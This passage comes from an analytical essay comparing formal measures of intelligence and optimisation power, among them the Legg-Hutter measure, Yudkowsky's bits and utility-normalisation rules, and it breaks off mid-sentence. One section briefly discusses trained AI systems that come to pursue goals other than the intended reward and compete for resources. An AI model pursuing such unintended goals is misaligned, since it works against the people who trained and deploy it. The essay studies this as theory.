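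Alexander found a further complication when environments can punish as well as reward. Suppose an agent has a cautious copy that stops acting once its total reward reaches 1. If rewards are never negative and doing nothing brings no reward, the copy can never rank higher, since the original keeps what it has and may gain more. With punishments, the original may lose its gains in some environments and gain much more in others. Alexander concludes that the ranking ought to depend on how averse to risk we are. An average of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities would determine which agent ranks higher, because those utilities already include an attitude to risk. Votes ignore the size of gains and losses, so the choice of ultrafilter has to supply that attitude. Alexander describes the ultrafilter as a catch-all for such choices.

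### Capable agents that ignore the reward

The weighted sum and the vote both score an agent by the reward it collects. Suppose a staple maker is faster than any rival at learning how each environment works, but treats the reward as just another observation and uses its knowledge to make staples. It will collect little reward wherever the reward depends on something other than staples, and both methods will rate it as unintelligent, as happened when we scored it on the paperclip function. Adding more environments does not help, because each one measures the agent against a goal it does not have. Such agents could arise in practice, since a system trained with rewards may come to pursue something that only accompanied reward during training.

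A later version of the measure, introduced in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021), allows negative rewards and therefore negative intelligence. With a suitable programming language, every environment has an equally complex mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other, and its total score is 0. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes this as a reasonable property for an intelligence measure. But it also gives the most skilful staple maker that ignores rewards the same score as a program that repeats a single action forever.

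Letting agents fully control their own rewards would make the test meaningless, because they could give themselves the maximum. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that in humans the reward is internal, as with the pain of touching something hot. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. If that system rewarded the staple maker for making staples, the test would suit its goal, but its reward scale would again have no link to any other agent's.

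*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) offers a broader definition, in which a judge compares what a system generates with a target concept. The Legg-Hutter measure is the special case where the target is reward-maximising behaviour and the judge is the reward signal. A judge that looked for staples would rate the staple maker highly, but somebody would have to justify choosing that judge.

Defenders of the measure can reply that it describes how useful an agent is for the tasks people assign to it. Alexander calls this pragmatic intelligence, and imagines someone evaluating a general-purpose AI for many well-defined tasks. Legg and Hutter likewise want to build powerful and flexible machines, and care about inner qualities only so far as they affect performance. A buyer who doesn't need staples has no use for even a brilliant staple maker, so the low score is correct for that buyer.

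This reply works only by narrowing the claim to agents with assigned tasks. Legg and Hutter hoped to measure humans, dogs, flies and robots alike, and a fly has no assigned task. The score could also badly mislead someone who wants to know what a machine might do to pursue its own goal. A staple maker that scores low on the tests would be no less formidable when competing with its neighbours for steel.

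## Counting how few outcomes would have been as good

A test with a common reward cannot measure how good the staple maker is at making staples. To compare agents on their own goals, we need a score that stays the same when we rescale their utility functions. We can get such a score by ignoring the size of the utilities and using only each agent's ranking of the outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its risks, proposed a score of this kind in 2008.

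### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target an agent has hit. The target contains every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The less likely the world was to land in that target by default, the more optimisation power the agent exerted. For an outcome x,

OP(x) = −log₂ P(u(y) ≥ u(x)),

where y is an outcome drawn from the default distribution P. If the outcomes are equally likely by default, we can simply count them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the default probability is 1/4 and the agent exerted 2 bits. The best outcome would have earned it 3 bits and the worst none.

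Each additional bit halves the default probability, so 20 bits mean a probability of about one in a million. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities are often extremely small. For example, shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The achieved outcome need not be the best possible. Yudkowsky points out in an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), that a Toyota Corolla is not the best car its atoms could form, but almost every other arrangement of them is worse.

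The set of outcomes at least as good as x depends only on the agent's ranking, so any change to the utility function that preserves the order does not change the score. For example, squaring the utilities of milk, coffee and tea changes which gambles the drinker accepts, but coffee is still the second best of the three drinks, so its score in bits stays the same.

The score also requires less of an agent than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does. The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, but its attitude to gambles doesn't matter. We can therefore score the people in Allais's experiments, who break the independence condition, but not a process whose ranking runs in a circle. *Optimization* gives an example from evolution, where one gene variant may displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first.

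### A unit that two agents can share

Suppose the default chance of getting at least as many paperclips as the paperclip maker produced was one in a thousand, and the default chance of getting at least as many staples as the staple maker produced was one in a million. The paperclip maker then scores about 10 bits and the staple maker about 20. Doubling the staple maker's utility function or adding a constant to it changes neither score. Probabilities have a fixed zero and unit that don't depend on anyone's preferences, so each extra bit means the same thing for both machines, that the default chance of doing as well is half as large. Once the default distribution is settled, which is a separate problem, the claim that the staple maker exerted more bits passes Suppes and Zinnes's test.

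A shared unit doesn't make the comparison neutral between goals, because an agent's maximum score depends on how rare its best outcomes are by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hesitated to credit much optimisation power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. If half of all default outcomes suit this person perfectly, they can score at most 1 bit, however skilled they are. An equally skilled person who wants one outcome in a million can score about 20 bits.

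### From outcomes to plans and policies

A gambler who wins a one-in-a-million prize gets about 20 bits through luck alone, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average number of bits across its possible outcomes.

This average is above 0 even for an agent without skill, because only an agent that is certain to get its worst outcome scores 0. With eight equally likely outcomes and no ties, an agent that acts at random averages about 1.1 bits, and with a very large number of outcomes it averages about 1.4.

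Yudkowsky also suggested scoring the plan itself by how "improbably" high its expected utility is among all possible plans. To do this, we count the plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. This requires a utility function, not just a ranking of outcomes, but any positive affine transformation of the function keeps the plans in the same order and so doesn't change the score. The same method works for policies.

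To calculate a plan's expected utility, an observer needs probabilities for its consequences, and a cleverer agent may have better ones. *Optimization* warns that the observer will then underestimate the agent. The main sign would be that the agent regularly achieves more utility than the observer expected from its plans.

A score by levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, applies the idea to actions. The aim was to give meaning to the claim that AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that taught itself board games, is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. If A is the set of available actions and â is the action that the agent chose, its score is

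C = −log (number of actions a in A with u(a) ≥ u(â) / number of actions in A).

The fraction is the probability that an action picked at random does at least as well as the agent's. Moving from the top 10% of actions to the top 1% adds about 3.3 bits, and so does moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

For a whole game, an "action" is a complete policy for playing it, and its utility is the probability of winning against a known range of opponents. AlphaZero would outscore Deep Blue if the fraction of Go policies that win as often as AlphaZero were smaller than the fraction of chess policies that win as often as Deep Blue. An examiner could estimate these fractions by sampling policies at random, but would never find one that plays as well as a good program. After a million failures, the examiner could conclude only that the program probably scores above 18 bits. levin suggests using a stronger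 player to find good policies more often and then correcting for the bias, but this requires a player at least about as capable as the one being tested. levin doesn't give a score for either program.

Another problem is that an agent can raise its score by repeating the same mediocre choice. Suppose an agent picks a number from 1 to 10, and its utility is the number it picks. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, so it scores about 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, its total is 16. Of the 100 possible pairs, 15 have a total of at least 16, so the score rises to 2.7 bits. Picking 8 every time gives 3.6 bits over three rounds and 4.3 over four.

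Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, replied to levin that the rival should be a random program instead of a random list of actions. Short programs would be more likely than long ones, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. A program that always picks 9 beats the agent however many rounds they play. If that program is 20 bits long, its probability is 2^(−20), so the agent can never score more than 20 bits. This limit depends on the programming language.

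### What the ranking leaves out

Suppose milk, coffee and tea are equally likely by default, and the drinker's utilities for them are again 0, 3 and 4. One policy always yields coffee, and another yields milk or tea with equal probability.

| Policy | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even gamble on milk or tea | 2 | 0.79 |

Coffee scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, because two of the three drinks are at least as good. Tea scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and milk scores 0, so the gamble averages 0.79. The drinker would choose coffee, but the gamble gets the higher score.

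This happens because averaging bits amounts to giving the agent a new utility function. For this drinker, the new utilities are 0, 0.58 and 1.58. They preserve the drinker's ranking but put coffee 37% of the way from milk to tea instead of 75%. If a gamble between tea and milk has a 37% to 75% chance of tea, the gamble has the higher average number of bits, but the drinker prefers coffee. The drinker would therefore score higher by acting against their own preferences.

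Ranking policies by expected utility avoids this reversal. Suppose the agent has four policies: choosing each of the three drinks for certain, and taking the even gamble. Two of the four are at least as good as coffee, and three are at least as good as the gamble, so coffee scores 1 bit and the gamble about 0.42. But this score still ignores how much better one policy is than another.

Alex Mennen made this objection in a comment on levin's post. One agent chooses a utility of 0.9 from the options 0, 0.9 and 1, and another chooses 0.1 from the options 0, 0.1 and 1. Both took the second best of three, so both score 0.58 bits, although the first got nearly everything it could have and the second got almost nothing. Rescaling the utilities would not remove this difference, because positive affine transformations preserve how far each choice lies between the agent's worst option and its best,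 which is nine tenths of the way for the first agent and one tenth for the second.

In levin's view, the first agent received a better payoff but was an equally good optimiser. If the result of every action is certain, the agents' preferences don't determine these fractions, because such an agent only needs a ranking. Mennen answered that an agent which knew the exact payoffs would have no reason to miss the best one, so we should assume it has to estimate them. A small error could then lead the first agent to confuse 0.9 with 1, while the second would have to make a large error to mistake 0.1 for the best option. In the discussion of *A universal score for optimizers*, levin concluded that neither this problem nor the one about repeated games seemed to have a good solution.

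Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimisation, defends the use of rankings in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He separates optimisation from agency and defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. Natural selection does this without weighing up probabilities, and so does gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks through small adjustments that reduce error. An agent does need a utility function, because its actions have uncertain results.

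Altair's distinction makes sense of the score for processes like natural selection, and he works mainly with deterministic systems. But the distinction doesn't help compare agents that face gambles. He says such agents need more than a ranking of outcomes, so a measure of how well they choose between gambles needs more too.

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong (2012) objected that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. If an AI's solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only a tiny bit better, he saw no reason to fear that AI. Some commenters replied that this is due to the problem being solved, not a fault in the score. Suppose all solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure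 of skill in searching, but the commenters who make it concede Armstrong's point that an agent with a high score may get very little more of what it wants than one with a low score.

### Effort

The score depends on which outcome the agent achieved, not on how it got there. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons. One brings about the best possible world for the agent, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first earns far more bits, although both are equally easy to press.

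Conversely, two tasks can earn equal bits but differ enormously in difficulty. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with making a logical formula true. Suppose a program must find the number y, written with 300 binary digits, for which x + y = z. Only one of the 2^300 candidates is right, so a correct answer earns 300 bits. Any calculator program can find it by subtracting. Now suppose a formula has 300 yes-or-no variables and only one setting of them makes it true. Finding that setting also earns 300 bits, but nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly.

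Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate question, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search can be easy for another. Chess might seem pointless to a much greater mind, which could write a simple program to play it. He thinks that how impressed people are also depends on effort. If a solution is obvious to us, we give its discoverer little credit, however unlikely it was to arise by chance. Deep Blue's programmers solved chess once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to search for good moves again in every game.

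Another commenter pointed out that if computing time doesn't count against an agent, the best method is usually to try every option. Armstrong replied that limited time already affects the score. If somebody is going to smash an AI in a year and its search takes longer than that, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The commenter answered that the score then depends on the deadline, since a search may fail in ten minutes and succeed in ten years. Armstrong accepted this, and would apply the score to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, not just to an algorithm.

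### Wealth, resources and breadth

If the score measures a whole system, it also counts whatever the system owns. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how this account distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. Armstrong wanted to measure how powerful a system actually is, so he later accepted that a foolish king would outscore a brilliant peasant.

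Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as optimisation power alone. "Efficient" means that an agent gets more credit for achieving the same result with fewer resources, and *Optimization* suggests dividing the agent's bits of optimisation power by the resources it used. A king who spends a fortune on what a peasant achieves with a few coins would rank below the peasant. Evolution would rank below human engineers, because it took billions of years and a planet full of species to produce its designs.

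Dividing by resources gives poor results, however. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, one mind gains 40 bits with a trillion operations and another gains 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same for both, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. Random search shows why, since it needs about twice as many tries for each additional bit. It would reach 40 bits after about a trillion tries and 80 bits only after about a trillion trillion. The ratio also favours trivial agents. An agent that gains one bit with one operation would be 25 billion times as efficient as either mind.

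Dividing by effort also does not remove the earlier difficulties. The two buttons take the same effort to press, so the gap between them stays as wide as before. A subtraction program gains its 300 bits with far fewer operations than a program that solves logical formulas, so it would rank as more intelligent.

Agents also use time, energy, memory and money, and we can add these up only if we know their relative values. Ranking outcomes removed one arbitrary unit, but dividing by total resources introduces another. Market prices would provide an exchange rate, but Yudkowsky objected that this only passes the problem on to the traders who set them. Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense. He would instead describe how an agent's output on a task changes with each input, although he admitted that it is hard to say which inputs count as intelligence.

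Yudkowsky conceded that the division was naive. He was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This answers Hanson's question about wealth when we can give two agents the same starting resources. When we can't, the agents remain unranked, as do some pairs in Pivato's ordering of well-being.

It is also hard to say which resources belong to an agent. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he might manage only a wooden bicycle. The same person born a century earlier would have had far less knowledge to use. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, so the bits do not all belong to the people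 on the building site.

"Cross-domain" means that an intelligent agent can handle many kinds of problem. Unlike Deep Blue, people can learn to build both dams and beehives. A program that solves logical formulas also has some breadth. Many practical problems, such as scheduling, can be written as formulas to make true, so the program can do much that a subtraction program cannot.

But no agent can be better at everything. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if an algorithm performs better than others on one class of problems, it must perform worse on another. Hibbard's finite test gave every agent the same score for a similar reason. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and means agents that do well in orderly worlds like ours. Anyone comparing agents must still decide which domains to include and how much weight to give each, as with the environments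 in Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue may well have scored more bits at chess than most people score at anything, so its place in the ranking depends on these weights.

The boundaries of a domain are also a choice. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under the rules of chess. Yudkowsky remarked that Kasparov could have knocked the computer off the table if any means of winning had been allowed.

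## Rescaling each utility function before comparing

Counting bits ignores the size of utility differences, which is why a gamble on milk or tea outscored coffee for a drinker who prefers coffee. The alternative keeps these sizes and uses the same rule to choose each utility function's zero and unit. Teachers do something similar when they compare a pupil's marks in two subjects by how far each is above the class average.

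Measuring the gain over the baseline already takes care of the zero. If p is the default distribution and q is the distribution of outcomes that the agent actually brings about, the gain is E_q(u) − E_p(u). To remove the unit as well, we can divide the gain by some measure S(u) of how spread out the utilities are:

score = (E_q(u) − E_p(u)) / S(u).

If S doubles when u doubles and stays the same when we add a constant to u, the score is the same for u and for every positive affine transformation of it. But many measures of spread have both of these properties.

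### Dividing by the baseline

In 2012 Altair suggested measuring optimisation by the rate at which expected utility rises, divided by the absolute value of expected utility. For two distributions, this becomes the gain in expected utility divided by |E_p(u)|, where p is the default distribution. Altair wanted the score to be positive whenever expected utility rises. He also wanted a constant score to mean exponential growth, as with money at a fixed rate of interest, because a process that improves itself gets increasing returns.

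Like the staple maker's ratio to its baseline, this score changes when we add a constant to the utility function. Altair noticed the problem and wondered whether utility has a natural zero. Perhaps having nothing should count as zero, since an agent with no resources can't do anything. But a person may prefer having nothing to being tortured, and their choices between gambles will be the same whichever number we give to having nothing. The ratio also grows without limit as the default average approaches zero. Mennen proposed dividing by a standard deviation instead, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

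### The rule decides the winner

Suppose milk, coffee and tea are again equally likely by default. The drinker's utilities for them are 0, 3 and 4. A tea purist, who cares only about getting tea, has utilities 0, 0 and 1. The drinker raises its average utility from 2.33 to 3.09, a gain of 0.76. The purist raises its chance of tea from 33% to 53%, which increases its average utility by 0.20. The table shows both gains divided by each of six measures of spread.

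| Gain divided by | Drinker | Tea purist | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (best minus worst) | 0.19 | 0.20 | Purist |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.42 | Drinker |
| Best minus mean | 0.46 | 0.30 | Drinker |
| Mean minus worst | 0.33 | 0.60 | Purist |
| Mean difference | 0.43 | 0.45 | Purist |
| Mean distance from the median | 0.57 | 0.60 | Purist |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is 1.70 for the drinker and 0.47 for the purist. The mean difference is the average gap between the utilities of two outcomes drawn independently from the default.

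Rescaling or shifting either utility function changes none of the twelve scores, so every comparison in the table passes Suppes and Zinnes's test once we have named the rule. But the drinker scores higher under two rules and the purist under four, even though neither agent's behavior changes, so we need a reason to prefer one rule before we can rank them.

### Outcomes that never happen

One such reason is that a score shouldn't depend on outcomes that cannot occur. Suppose we add poison to the list of drinks, with a utility of −1,000 for the drinker and no chance of being served. If we divide by the range, this addition cuts the score from 0.19 to less than 0.001. The 10,000 staples that the staple maker could not reach had the same effect. Dividing by the mean minus the worst has the same problem.

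The poison doesn't affect the standard deviation under the default, because the default gives it zero probability. The standard deviation is still very sensitive to rare disasters, since it depends on squared distances from the mean. If the default included a one in ten thousand chance of poison and the drinker always avoided it, the drinker's gain would rise to 0.86 but its score would drop from 0.45 to about 0.08.

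*Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the worst outcome in another way and keeps Yudkowsky's logarithm. We measure every utility from the worst one, then calculate what fraction of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of this fraction. Without poison on the list, the drinker's utilities above the worst are 0, 3 and 4, so tea accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Coffee and tea together account for all of it, so coffee scores 0.

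Adding a terrible but impossible outcome raises the score under this measure. The essay claims the opposite, and rejects the measure because such an outcome could make the score as low as one likes. With poison at −1,000, milk is 1,000 above the worst outcome, coffee 1,003 and tea 1,004. Because these values are nearly equal, the fraction for any drink is close to the default probability of doing at least as well. Tea now scores 1.58 bits and coffee 0.58, almost exactly what they score when we count only the ranking. The score therefore loses nearly all the information about magnitudes that the measure was meant to add.

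### Giving every function an equal say

Philosophers have studied the choice of rule most closely for a different purpose, which is choosing the option that does best on average across several moral theories when one is unsure which theory is correct. Each theory assigns every option a number on its own scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of halving average well-being to quadruple the population. An average utilitarian would consider this wrong and a total utilitarian would consider it required, but neither theory provides a way to compare the strength of its reasons with the other's.

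They judge each rule by whether theories that a person thinks equally likely have equal influence on that person's decisions. This test counts against the best-minus-mean rule. Suppose another agent has the reverse of the drinker's preferences, with utilities 4, 1 and 0. The differences between the drinks are the same size for both agents, so their utility functions should have the same unit. But best minus mean is 1.67 for the drinker and 2.33 for the other agent, and mean minus worst gives the same two values the other way round.

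They argue against dividing by the range with the example of Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism that recognises nothing better than ten billion happy lives and nothing worse than ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that divides all acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as wrong on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. She therefore has to tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the second theory were 0.000001%. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the influence of a theory that puts nearly every act at one of two extremes.

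They also offer a geometric argument for the standard deviation. List a function's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point. Functions that give every option the same number lie on a diagonal line, and a function on this line has no influence on any decision. A function's say could therefore be its distance from the line. The nearest point on the line has the function's mean m in every coordinate, so the distance is

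√((u₁ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²),

which is √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for every function, equal distances mean equal standard deviations.

This argument assumes straight-line distance. If we add up the gaps in each coordinate instead, the nearest point is at the median, and the argument supports rescaling by the mean distance from the median. If we use only the largest gap, it supports rescaling by the range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

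They also argue from voting power, by adding a tiny amount of confidence in one theory and seeing how this affects decisions. Giving every theory the same chance of changing the decision requires equalising mean differences, while giving every theory the same expected gain, measured in its own normalised units, requires equalising variances, and therefore standard deviations. They find the second approach more natural because getting one's way matters more in some decisions than in others. They tentatively prefer the standard deviation because it does well in both arguments.

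Giving each agent a fair say in a joint decision is different from measuring its skill fairly. No one has to choose a single policy for the paperclip maker and the staple maker, so neither needs protection from the other's influence. The equal-say argument would help us rank agents only if it established how different utility scales really compare, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether it does.

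Their work also shows a problem with choosing the unit afresh for each decision. When there are only two options, every rule in the table keeps only which option each theory prefers, not how strongly. The decision then becomes a majority vote weighted by confidence, and a series of such votes can rank options in a circle, as happened when three environments ranked three agents. To avoid such circles, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would fix one unit for all the decisions a person might face. This also allows some decisions to matter more than others, but it requires a probability for every possible decision.

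### Measuring the spread of policies

The poison problem arises because the range covers every outcome anyone can list. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Armstrong instead applies the rules to the expected utilities of the policies available to the agent. If no policy leads to poison, poison has no effect on the range. Armstrong also excludes any function that gives all policies the same expected utility, since the agent can't change that expected utility.

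The best-minus-mean rule appeals to him most, because an agent's purpose is to move the outcome from what a random policy would bring to what the best policy would bring. The difference in utility between the two is also the most that an agent ignorant of its own goal would give up to learn it, if it would otherwise pick a policy at random. The worst policy has no similar role, since no competent agent would choose it.

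Even so, Armstrong found that the range has the best formal properties. Suppose the drinker orders from a machine with one button per drink, and somebody adds a second button for tea. If a random policy presses each button equally often, the mean rises from 2.33 to 2.75 and best minus mean falls from 1.67 to 1.25. The standard deviation changes too, but the range is still 4. We could avoid this by splitting a single button's probability between the two tea buttons, but then somebody has to decide which policies count as copies.

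Irrelevant information causes another problem for the standard deviation. Suppose the drinker sees before ordering that the menu is printed in either black or blue ink, with equal probability. A policy now specifies a drink for each colour, so there are nine policies instead of three. Each policy's expected utility is the average of two drinks' utilities, so the policies' expected utilities are closer to the mean overall. The standard deviation falls from 1.70 to 1.20, and the same gain counts for 41% more. An agent could therefore score higher than an equally successful rival just by noticing the ink colour. The best, worst and mean expected utilities do not change, so rules that use only these are unaffected.

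Repetition has a similar effect. The agent that picks 8 from the numbers 1 to 10 gains 2.5 over the mean, which is 0.87 standard deviations. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, it gains 5, but the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √2, so the score rises to 1.23. Dividing by the range instead gives 0.28 in both cases, because the range doubles along with the gain. Using the range would therefore solve the problem with repeated games that levin could not solve.

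Critics object that the range depends on policies nobody would ever follow. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value on every scale, because most real decisions are about small changes to present circumstances. But a dollar would be worth very little to a staple maker with almost no use for money, so rescaling would make its smallest success look enormous. To fix this, the commenter proposed replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources.

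All the rules agree in one case, where two utility functions take the same values in a different order. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) considers this case. For example, one drinker assigns 0, 3 and 4 to milk, coffee and tea, and another assigns 4, 0 and 3. If the drinks are equally likely by default, both functions have the same range, mean and standard deviation. Armstrong argues that an agent unsure which of these functions is its own can treat its uncertainty as being about which drink is behind which label. It then has a single utility function, so ordinary expected utility theory applies. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the conclusion depends on choosing a convenient way to match the labels. Armstrong answered that every other matching gives the same recommendation. He called the result suggestive and not a proof, and few pairs of agents have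 utility functions related in this way.

### Scores anchored to human play

Computer scientists face a simpler version of the problem when they test a program on many video games, since a good score may be 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another. A common solution is to rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1:

(program − random) / (human − random).

This formula fixes the zero and the unit, but the unit depends on how well the human played. Suppose random play earns 100 points in each of two games. In the first, the human earns 110 and the program 200, so the program scores 10. In the second, the human earns 1,100 and the program 600, so the program scores 0.5. The average is 5.25, and nearly all of it comes from the game in which the human barely beat random play.

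### Turning utility into description length

Information theory seems to offer a unit that nobody has to choose. A good code gives short descriptions to likely outcomes. An outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to describe in a suitable code. For example, if the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house, turning a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

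The suitable code comes from treating utilities as logarithms of probabilities. For a finite list of outcomes, let

P(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^(u(y)) over all outcomes y and makes the probabilities add up to one. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since Z is the same for every outcome, each additional unit of utility saves exactly one bit, and the policy with the highest expected utility has the shortest expected description.

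For the drinker, Z = 1 + 8 + 16 = 25. Milk takes 4.64 bits, coffee 1.64 and tea 0.64, so switching from milk to tea saves 4 bits. If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, Z becomes 321, the lengths become 8.33, 2.33 and 0.33 bits, and the same switch saves 8 bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the number of bits saved is simply the gain in utility. The drinker's gain of 0.76 is therefore 0.76 bits on the original scale and 1.52 bits on the doubled one, although its preferences are the same on both.

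johnswentworth notes that each utility function has a whole family of codes, one for every positive scaling factor. In the comments, however, he says that compression gives a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small. The example under discussion is a person who likes three quarters of 2^100 possible worlds and dislikes the rest. A code for the liked worlds alone needs 99.58 bits instead of 100, so satisfying this person takes very little compression. But the saving of 0.42 bits is simply the optimisation power of hitting a target with a default probability of 3/4. To get it from the translation, we have to let the scaling factor grow without limit, so that disliked worlds have infinitely long descriptions. With utilities of 1 and 0 and a scaling factor of 1, moving from a disliked world to a liked one saves 1 bit. With a factor of 10, it saves 10.

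### Seven conditions on a measure

Another approach is to write down what a good measure should do and see which measures qualify. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, derived his measure of information from a few such conditions. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, attempted the same for optimisation in 2023. They considered a score OP(p, q, u) that depends on the default, the achieved distribution and the utility function, with a finite number of outcomes. They wanted it to have seven properties:

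1. Continuity: a slight change in p, q or u changes the score only slightly.
2. Scaling: multiplying u by a positive number does not change the score.
3. Translation: adding a constant to u does not change the score.
4. Zero: the score is 0 if expected utility is the same under q as under p.
5. Strict monotonicity: for a given default, higher expected utility means a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if q is a mixture of two distributions, its score is the same mixture of their scores.
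7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

The last property is informal. An interesting measure would reveal something that is hard to see from the utility functions alone, and a weird one would depend on things like an impossible poison.

Yudkowsky's bits have the scaling, translation and convex-linearity properties but lack continuity, the zero property and strict monotonicity. For example, if we raise the utility of coffee from 3.99 to 4, coffee ties with tea, and the score for achieving tea drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58.

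MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure with the first six properties must be the expected value of a normalised utility function. In the proof, p and u are fixed, and v(x) is the score for achieving outcome x with certainty, so v is itself a utility function. Any distribution q is a mixture of certain outcomes, so by convex-linearity its score is the sum of q(x) · v(x) over all outcomes, which is the expected value of v.

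By strict monotonicity, whenever one distribution has higher expected utility than another under u, it also does under v. If two distributions tie under u, moving a little probability between outcomes can make either of them slightly better or slightly worse, and the resulting order is the same under v. Letting the amount moved shrink to zero shows that the original distributions also tie under v. So u and v represent the same preferences between gambles, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem v = au + b, with a greater than zero.

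The zero property requires the expected value of v under the default to be 0, which gives b = −a · E_p(u). Hence

OP(p, q, u) = a · (E_q(u) − E_p(u)).

The factor a may depend on p and u but not on q. By the scaling and translation properties, it must halve when u doubles and stay the same when we add a constant to u. If we write S for 1/a, we get the formula at the start of this section, the gain divided by a measure of spread. Conversely, any formula of this kind has the first six properties if S is always positive and varies continuously with p and u. The six properties therefore don't determine the unit, and the contest between the drinker and the purist shows how much the choice of unit matters.

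As stated, the conditions allow u to be constant, but no measure can then have the first five properties. For any nonconstant u, the functions u, u/2, u/3 and so on all have the same score, by the scaling property. They approach the function that is 0 everywhere, which scores 0 because its expected value never changes. By continuity, u would then score 0 for every achieved distribution, which contradicts strict monotonicity. We must therefore exclude constant functions, as Armstrong does.

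With that repair, dividing by the range satisfies all six conditions. Dividing by the standard deviation under the default satisfies them only if the default leaves some uncertainty about utility, because otherwise the standard deviation is 0.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel illustrate their result by dividing the gain by u(x₁) − u(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes. This works only for agents that prefer x₁ to x₂. If x₁ is tea and x₂ is milk, the drinker's gain of 0.76 scores 0.19. An agent with utility 0 for tea and 4 for milk that also gains 0.76 scores −0.19, because the denominator is negative. Using the absolute value of the difference corrects the sign, but an agent that is nearly indifferent between tea and milk would still get a very large score for a small gain.

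### The smallest change that would do as well

Finding an interesting measure probably means giving up one of the six formal properties. A reader of the proposal doubted strict monotonicity. A menial job may earn someone who wants money more than an armed robbery would, but getting away with the robbery is harder, so a measure of difficulty would rank the robbery higher. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought this reasonable, but suggested that we may want to credit only useful optimisation.

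The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up convex-linearity instead. His measure is based on disturbance, which is how far a distribution is from the default, regardless of anyone's goal. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small benefit scores low if a minor change would have done as well.

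The usual measure of disturbance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the default p and another distribution r, it is

D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x) / r(x)).

D(p‖r) is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for r. Garrabrant's score for a gain is the smallest value of D(p‖r) among all distributions r with E_r(u) ≥ E_q(u). The score depends only on the agent's ranking of gambles, so rescaling the utility function cannot change it. It still reflects the relative sizes of utility differences, because the ranking of gambles depends on them.

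Suppose there are two outcomes, each with a default probability of 0.5, and the agent raises the probability of the better one to 0.9. Any distribution that does at least as well must give the better outcome a probability of 0.9 or more, and the closest of these to the default is 0.9 itself. The score is

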